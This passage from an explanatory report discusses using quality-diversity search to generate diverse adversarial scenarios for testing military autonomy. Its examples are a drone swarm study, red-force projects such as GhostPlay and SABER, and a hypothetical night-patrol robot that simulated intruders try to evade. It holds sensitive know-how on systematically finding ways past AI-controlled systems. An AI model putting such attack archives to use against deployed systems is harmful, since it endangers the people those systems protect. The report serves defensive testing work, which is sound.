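where c is a preferred distance, σ sets how gradually the force changes around it, and k and t set the strength of the two parts. With k = 5, t = −0.1, c = 500 meters and σ = 100 meters, a neighbor 600 meters away attracts the drone with a strength of about 9.7, and one 400 meters away repels it equally strongly. The drone therefore tends to stay 500 meters away. The average of the eight pulls gives the drone's velocity. (The least visited square supplies only a direction, so the formula does not apply to it.) MAP-Elites varies the settings, 29 of which affect the result.

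The behavior descriptor has one measure for each of the three jobs: how often the drones visit a typical square, how large an area their network covers, and how much their estimates of the transmitter's position vary. Dividing these measures into 10, 100 and 10 intervals gives 10,000 cells. Fitness is higher for controllers with weaker forces, which move the drones more gently and save battery power, and it does not depend on success at the jobs.

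The search tested 40,000 controllers per run. Across eight runs, it filled an average of 2,031 cells, or 20.3% of the cells available. Many of the empty cells are probably impossible to fill, because drones that range widely cannot stay within radio contact.

### How noise filled cells that should have been empty

The swarm simulation is partly random, like MADRID's football matches, but here the randomness affects the descriptor and not the fitness, which comes directly from the controller's settings. One unusual run can therefore put a controller in an empty cell where it does not belong.

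Engebraaten and colleagues measured the damage by rerunning every controller in finished archives and re-sorting the controllers by their average behavior. They compared archives from searches that tested each candidate 1, 5 or 10 times.

| | 1 test per candidate | 5 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled by the search | 2,937 | 1,957 | 1,841 |
| Still filled after 20 reruns each | 823 | 857 | 859 |
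| Still filled after 100 reruns each | 700 | 724 | 743 |

With one test per candidate, 76% of the apparent variety disappeared because many controllers that had seemed different belonged in the same cell. The network feature is divided into 100 narrow intervals, so ordinary variation between runs can easily move a controller into a different interval.

Running more tests per candidate during the search made the archive's size less misleading, but hardly increased the number of behaviors that survived rerunning. The researchers chose five tests as a compromise. Their results suggest that a tester with a slow simulator could save simulations by searching with one test per candidate and then rerunning the 2,937 behaviors kept by the search 20 times each. This takes 40,000 + 58,740 = 98,740 simulations and leaves 823 behaviors. Searching with five tests and then rerunning takes 200,000 + 39,140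 = 239,140 simulations and leaves 857, a 4% increase that could easily be due to chance.

However, reruns after the search cannot restore good candidates that the search wrongly rejected. This matters more in an adversary search, where the fitness is also noisy. Engebraaten and colleagues suggest limiting how long each solution can stay in the archive, or retesting those that stay for a long time.

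The most extreme behaviors were often the least reliable. When the researchers ran selected controllers 1,000 times, they found that those at the edge of the archive were often there because of an unusually lucky run, one at the edge of the controller's own range of results. A tester who picks the strangest opponents from an archive should therefore rerun them first.

### Turning the swarm into an opponent

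The Norwegian archive contains varied behaviors for one's own side. To use them for an opposing force, a tester would first have to add the system under test to the simulation and change the fitness to measure how badly that system performs. The Swiss-funded battle game similarly scores an army by the damage it causes. Gentle flight could remain as a limit on what the drones can do.

The drones would also need to perceive their opponent. None of the eight inputs includes a defender's position, so the present swarm could get past a defender only by accident. Adding inputs for the nearest defender and for whatever it protects would let the search find evasion or distraction tactics. The swarm would still be unable to carry out some tactics. Engebraaten and colleagues write that their controller is poorly suited to fixed formations, and that more complex behavior may require a controller that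 tracks which stage of a plan it is in.

The behavior descriptor would need to change as well. Network coverage matters to an operator choosing a swarm, but two swarms with different coverage may call for the same response from a defender. The number of directions the drones approach from, or how close together they arrive, might distinguish better between opponents.

Any new feature needs checking for loopholes. When the researchers measured exploration by the average number of visits per square, the search produced drones that shuttled between two squares. They switched to the median, which stays low unless the drones visit at least half of the squares.

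Building one archive took about 2,112 hours of processor time, even without an opponent in the simulation. A first step that needs less computation would be to run the roughly 700 reproducible behaviors, unchanged, against the system under test. They would probably make weak opponents because the search did not select them for causing trouble, but any that did cause trouble could be starting points for a new search.

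## What it would take to test military autonomy this way

Military testers already want much of what a quality-diversity (QD) search provides. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers non-binding advice to the government teams that test military robots during development. Much of that advice deals with the number of situations a robot may face. Weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly units and enemy actions can combine into billions or trillions of conditions, and a robot without a human operator has to handle them itself.

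### What the Pentagon asks of its testers

The department advises testers to alternate between fast simulations, which cover many scenarios roughly, and a few accurate tests, including live ones, which check whether the simulated results hold. Simulation should complement live testing, not replace it. Where practical, the simulator should run the robot's actual software, and the government should own the simulator so that the results do not depend on the developer.

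The guidebook's section on adversarial testing describes simulated enemy forces, controlled by AI, that look for weaknesses in repeated rounds with "diverse attack vectors". The department lists three drawbacks: assumptions about the enemy may be wrong, the staff and infrastructure cost money, and repeated attacks wear out the vehicles. It suggests only one technical paper for further reading, about generating simulated tests for autonomous vehicles.

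Another section covers automated searches for outliers and performance boundaries. It lists RAPT, the Johns Hopkins laboratory's boundary-search program, as one tool and recommends using such searches to decide where to test in the real world. Neither section mentions quality diversity, although an archive of varied attacks would serve the purposes of both.

### Red forces that learn

In military exercises, Blue is one's own side and Red is the opponent. Red usually follows a script or established tactics, but several projects have tried to create a Red that learns instead.

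The US defense research agency DARPA ran a project called COMBAT, short for Constructive Machine-learning Battles with Adversary Tactics. According to DARPA, it aimed to model the behavior of a Red brigade that adapts to Blue's actions, and to produce several feasible Red plans instead of one. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, featured the project in *COMBAT* (2023), so testers were interested in it. But its stated use was in war games, where it would challenge human Blue players and prompt them to develop new tactics. DARPA now lists the project as complete, and its summary includes no results.

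A US Army project that began in 2025 is closer to testing autonomy. The Automotive Research Center's *A3GENT* describes adaptive Red forces for evaluating "virtual crew members", AI systems that would help operate vehicles. The researchers want the Red forces to learn good tactics and to keep producing unfamiliar ones, so that the crew members do not overfit to a few strategies. They plan to combine reinforcement learning, generative networks and game theory.

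The German armed forces' research center funded GhostPlay, which trains Red and Blue against each other. Whenever one side finds a successful policy, the other learns to counter it. *Are You REDy*, a 2026 article funded by the same center, reports results from a simulated drone attack on an automated air-defense gun. Drones that flew low and slowly succeeded in 4 of 10 missions, and those that also coordinated succeeded in 8 of 10. The article promotes the simulator to allied forces, and the results come from that simulator alone.

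GhostPlay's method resembles the alternating search in GAME, and the article says it produces materially different scenarios, not just variations on a script. But the article doesn't describe an archive that would keep a weaker attack because it is unusual. A talk announced in ITEC's *From scripted to adaptive* (2026) proposed adding self-learning opponents to simulators that armed forces already own. Testers would not have to build a new simulator, but the talk was mainly about training people.

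Another DARPA program, SABER, attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. In answers to prospective contractors, DARPA (2025) called the ability to create new and diverse attack effects "a heavy focus" and said repeatability would matter too. A QD search with repeated runs would aim for both.

A limited search of the web and research preprints found no public military test program described as using quality diversity or MAP-Elites. The closest public work is the Swiss-funded battle game by Anne and colleagues, which tested no real system, and the Norwegian swarm study, which did not look for failures. Classified programs may use the method.

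### A hypothetical patrol robot

This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. An unarmed robot patrols the grounds of a military base at night and alerts human guards when it detects an intruder. The testers have a simulator that runs the robot's real software, and they want to know which kinds of intruders it misses.

The robot's engineers should not choose the features in the behavior descriptor on their own, because they would tend to pick differences they have already designed for. Guards know how people move around the base, and people who play intruders in exercises know what they would try. An independent test team could collect suggestions from all three groups and fix the list before the search starts, so that nobody can later pick features that make the robot look good.

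A structured hazard analysis could provide more suggestions. The Department of Defense describes one that experts carried out before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, but the experts found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures.

Suppose the testers choose three features: the intruder's average speed (5 intervals), the share of the intruder's route that the robot could see (8 intervals), and what the intruder knows about the patrol (nothing, the patrol's route, or the robot's position at every moment). This makes 5 × 8 × 3 = 120 cells. The search can also vary the weather, the starting point and the number of intruders without adding cells for them.

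**What counts as failure.** An alarm is useful only if the guards can respond in time. Let w be the number of minutes between the alarm and the intruder's arrival at a protected building, and g the number of minutes the guards need to get there. The testers could define fitness as

fitness = 1 − min(w, 2g) / (2g)

With g = 4, an alarm six minutes ahead scores 0.25, an alarm one minute ahead scores 0.875, and no alarm scores 1. Any score above 0.5 is a failure, because the guards arrive too late.

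The robot can also fail in other ways, such as running into a pedestrian or raising the alarm about a member of staff. These failures need their own searches or cells. If the testers added all failures into one score, a scenario with many false alarms could displace one with a missed intruder.

Some intruders will come from places that no patrol could see in time. As with the football team, the testers can compare the robot with a reference, such as the same robot on a different patrol route. If no route leads to a timely alarm, the robot's software probably did not cause the failure. The base commander would still want to know, because that part of the fence may need a fixed camera.

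Simulated intruders should be limited to what a real intruder could do. They should not be able to run at full speed for half an hour or walk through walls. Limiting what they know is harder. If every simulation starts with the robot at the same point on its route, the search will sooner or later find an intruder who crosses open ground when the robot faces away. The search has thousands of attempts to get that timing right, but a real intruder may have only one.

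Starting the robot at a random point in each run removes this advantage. Intruders in the "knows nothing" cells then have to succeed on average over many starting points. Those in the "knows its position" cells may react to the robot's movements. They represent an intruder with an observer or inside help. The archive would show how much of the robot's protection depends on secrecy.

Before trusting the result, testers could have people act out a sample of the stored intrusions on the site. If nobody can follow a route at the required speed, the simulator's limits on human movement need correcting.

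### What the simulations would cost

If one simulated intrusion takes 30 minutes, the computing time is easy to work out:

| Search | Simulations | Total time | Time on 100 parallel copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, evolving intruders | 10,000 | 5,000 hours | 50 hours |
| Both sides evolving, as in the battle game | 2 million | 1 million hours | about 417 days |

A tester with a finished robot needs only the smaller search, which fits into a long weekend and runs an average of 83 simulations for each of the 120 cells. Evolving both sides at this speed is not feasible for most projects.

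The random starting points add to the computing time. Five runs per intruder require 50,000 simulations, which take a little over ten days on 100 copies. Rerunning the 120 finished elites 50 times each, to remove those that were merely lucky, takes another 30 hours. Every new version of the software also needs a new search, so ten versions would take about three weeks even with one run per intruder.

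It may be impossible to speed up each run. The Department of Defense points out that the software that makes a robot's decisions may work properly only in real time, so running it faster would make the simulation less realistic. In that case, simulating a 30-minute patrol takes 30 minutes on any computer, and the only way to finish a set of runs sooner is to run more copies at once. That requires access to the developer's software, which the department says programs may have to negotiate in their contracts.

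GhostPlay's drone study shows what a funded military project can afford. According to *Are You REDy*, it ran about 1.8 million scenarios in three and a half weeks on a cluster of 200 computers. This comes to

200 × 3.5 × 7 × 24 × 60 / 1,800,000 ≈ 3.9 minutes

of one computer's time per scenario. At that speed, the 2 million battles of a two-sided search would take 100 computers about 54 days instead of 417. So a search on the scale of GAME is possible for a large project with a fast simulator. A surrogate model could reduce the number of full simulations, though in the shared-table experiments it lost its advantage when the search also varied the person's behavior.

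### Why an archive is not a failure rate

Suppose the finished archive has failures in 30 of its 120 cells. It would be a mistake to conclude that the robot misses a quarter of all intruders. The true probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ P(i) · P(failure | i), summed over all cells i

where P(i) is the share of intrusions that fall into cell i, and P(failure | i) is how often the robot fails in that cell. An archive contains neither number. It gives a common kind of intrusion and a very rare one a single cell each, and it stores only the worst intruder found in a cell, not the average one.

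For example, 60% of intruders might walk in along the road, and the robot might miss 1% of them. Another 0.1% might approach in an unusual way that the robot misses 90% of the time. If the robot never fails otherwise, its overall failure rate is

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0069

or about 0.7%. In the archive, the two weaknesses look equally important, or the rare one looks worse.

Testers can estimate P(failure | i) by running random intruders within each cell, but they cannot get P(i) from a simulator. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues argue that statistical sampling will not work for autonomous systems because nobody is likely to know how often the relevant situations occur, "even in the absence of an adversary".

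Adversaries also change how often they use each approach in response to the robot. Once intruders learn about the unusual approach, they will all use it, and the failure rate will rise from 0.7% to 90%. The best argument for the archive is that a list of weaknesses is more useful than an average over past intrusions when an opponent can choose the scenario. Sparrow and colleagues add that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps all at once. Intruders may therefore be able to exploit a rare weakness in one patrol robot at every base that uses the model.

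The objection still fully applies to accidents. To estimate how often the robot will run into a pedestrian, the testers need random samples of ordinary nights and records from actual use.

### Features that nobody thought to measure

The archive could be full and still miss an obvious weakness. Suppose the robot ignores anyone pushing a bicycle because its training data labeled bicycles as harmless. If the simulator has no bicycles, the search cannot find this failure.

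If the search can give intruders bicycles but has no feature for them, intruders with bicycles will win the cells for every speed and every kind of route. The archive will then appear to hold dozens of different failures, although they all have the same cause, and it will have discarded intruders who got in by other means but scored slightly lower.

Replaying the elites would probably expose the bicycles, as it exposed the two bottles in a row. The engineers could then correct the robot and search again.

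As an independent check, people who haven't seen the archive can attack the robot. If they find ten successful attacks and the archive contains seven of them, the other three point to missing features or parameters. Finding all ten in the archive is encouraging but not conclusive, since the attackers and the testers may have overlooked the same things. The Department of Defense recommends that such red teaming continue after the robot enters service, along with constant monitoring, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare.

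### Failures that belong to the simulator

A search that rewards failure also finds errors in the simulator, as it did at the shared table, and military simulators have more places where such errors can occur. The Department of Defense says that different simulation platforms calculate rotations differently, and that models of motion and force often trade accuracy for speed, especially on rough ground or with several vehicles.

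Testers can identify false failures by replaying each failure, first in a second simulator if there is one and then with the real robot. Simulator bugs found this way are worth knowing about, since the project will use the same simulator for other decisions. A few false failures do little harm if testers treat each archive entry as a possible failure to check.

Failures that don't appear in the simulator are a more serious problem. If the simulated camera works better in fog than the real one, the archive will show harmless results in the cells where the robot is weakest, and nobody will choose those cells for a live trial. So some live trials should test scenarios that looked safe in simulation.

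A small number of these trials gives only weak reassurance. If the robot succeeds in all 20 of 20 randomly chosen live runs, its true failure rate in such scenarios could still be as high as 14%, because a robot that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Opponents that no real force would send

An evolved intruder may do things that make sense only inside the simulation. Language models that play the enemy may also behave unrealistically. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory told SIGNAL Media that it is hard to tell how well language models imitate American players in war games, and much harder to tell how well they imitate an adversary.

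One answer is to start from real behavior. *CaDRE* (2024) uses a QD algorithm to generate dangerous driving scenarios from recordings of real traffic. Testers of the patrol robot could record people playing intruders in exercises and let the search vary those recordings. Keeping the variations closer to the recordings would make the intruders more believable but limit how many new tactics the search could find.

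Another answer is human review. DARPA's SCEPTER program develops machine-generated military strategies. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems harnesses strategic chaos to speed up defence planning* reports that the plan is to evaluate them in trusted simulators "with thorough human review". Reviewing 120 intruders by hand would take a few days at most.

But reviewers should reject only attacks that an opponent could not carry out, and keep those they merely think an opponent would not try. The American military exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 service members. *Are You REDy* recounts that the Red commander, Paul Van Riper, used unconventional tactics and won major victories in the opening hours. The command in charge then restarted the exercise and restricted Red to ensure that Blue would succeed. A review panel could do the same to an archive by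 deleting every attack that seems unfair.

Scripted opponents are open to the same criticism, since a script also contains somebody's assumptions about the enemy. Nikolaidis sets a reasonable standard that scenarios worth generating should be hard to find but able to occur in reality. People can check whether an intruder would have the physical ability, equipment and knowledge to carry out a scenario. Judging whether anyone would choose to do so requires intelligence about particular opponents, and the answer can change in a week.

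### A collection of working attacks

A successful search produces an archive of detailed instructions for getting past the robot, sorted by type. Anyone who steals it gets the results of thousands of hours of computing. They also get alternatives in case the first attack stops working, whereas an ordinary test report might describe one or two weaknesses.

Even after engineers correct the software, robots remain vulnerable until they receive the update. Small changes to an old attack may also defeat the new version, as they did with the Go program KataGo. Identical robots are likely to share weaknesses, so a file about one base may be useful against many.

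The main reply is that an opponent may be able to run the same search. Someone who captures a robot, or buys a similar civilian model, can build a simulator and look for the same failures. In that case the base is safer if its own engineers find them first. The argument is weaker if the opponent has no access to the software, because the archive may then be the only record of the attacks.

In either case, the testers can limit the damage by handling the parts separately. The search program and the list of features reveal fairly little and could circulate among researchers. The attacks need the same protection as any other list of weaknesses in military equipment. Engineers fixing a fault need only its cause and a few examples from the archive. A summary for decision-makers could report how many cells hold failures without identifying them.

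Secrecy reduces the number of people who can look at the results, and both the review of realism and the search for missing features depend on reviewers with different experience. In SABER, contractors asked whether a dispersed group of attackers could contribute if only members with security clearance carried out the operation. DARPA replied that the red-teaming would take place on site, which makes dispersed work difficult, though much of the research between events could probably remain unclassified.

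### Uses that do not need a failure rate

An archive could already help testers choose live trials. Suppose the patrol robot's test range allows 24 runs, as many as the Navy's range allowed for the underwater vehicle. The testers could rerun all the elites in simulation, discard the unreliable ones, and group the rest by apparent cause. They might then try the eight most serious failures with different causes twice each, which would leave eight runs for scenarios that were safe in simulation. Pairing each failure with a nearby success from a boundary search would take more runs.

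Testers can also **compare versions** of the software, but they need two tests. They first replay the old archive against the new version. The Department of Defense recommends adding known failures to the tests that engineers repeat after every change. The replay makes the new version look better than it is, because the engineers wrote it with those failures in mind. So the testers also run a new search against each version, with the same features and the same number of simulations, and compare how many reproducible failures each search finds.

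With several versions of the robot and several archives, testers could run a tournament. The measures that Anne and colleagues propose for contests would then show whether any version is free of serious weaknesses.

The most immediate use is finding design flaws. One reproducible failure, however rare, is enough to start an investigation. Engineers need to know whether the robot did not see the intruder, mistook him for a guard, or recognized him and chose not to raise the alarm. Sparrow and colleagues stress that testers cannot tell these apart from the outside and need instruments that record what happens inside the software. With these records, engineers can group failures by the step that went wrong, which is more useful for repairs than grouping them by the intruder's speed.

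None of this is enough to certify that the robot is safe. For systems that contain explosives, Sparrow and colleagues cite typical limits of less than one catastrophic failure in a million or in ten million. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below p, a robot has to complete n random runs without any failure, where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

For p = one in a million, this is about 3 million runs. At 30 minutes each, they would take 625 days on 100 parallel copies, and the result would hold only if no run failed. The runs would also have to reflect how often each situation occurs in reality, which nobody knows. The 10,000 runs of a QD search cannot count toward the total, because the search selected them for causing trouble.

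Sparrow and colleagues note that other fields with this problem build a reasoned argument from many kinds of evidence, including analysis of the design. An archive could help mainly by disproving parts of that argument. If the developer claims that the robot detects anyone who walks across open ground, one reproducible exception refutes the claim. A search that finds no exception supports the claim only as far as the simulator, features and number of runs allow.

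The Department of Defense also suggests certifying autonomous systems one task at a time, much as people earn qualifications, and withholding approval for tasks without enough evidence. If nearly all the failures in the archive happen in fog, the base could let the robot patrol on clear nights and send human guards on foggy ones.
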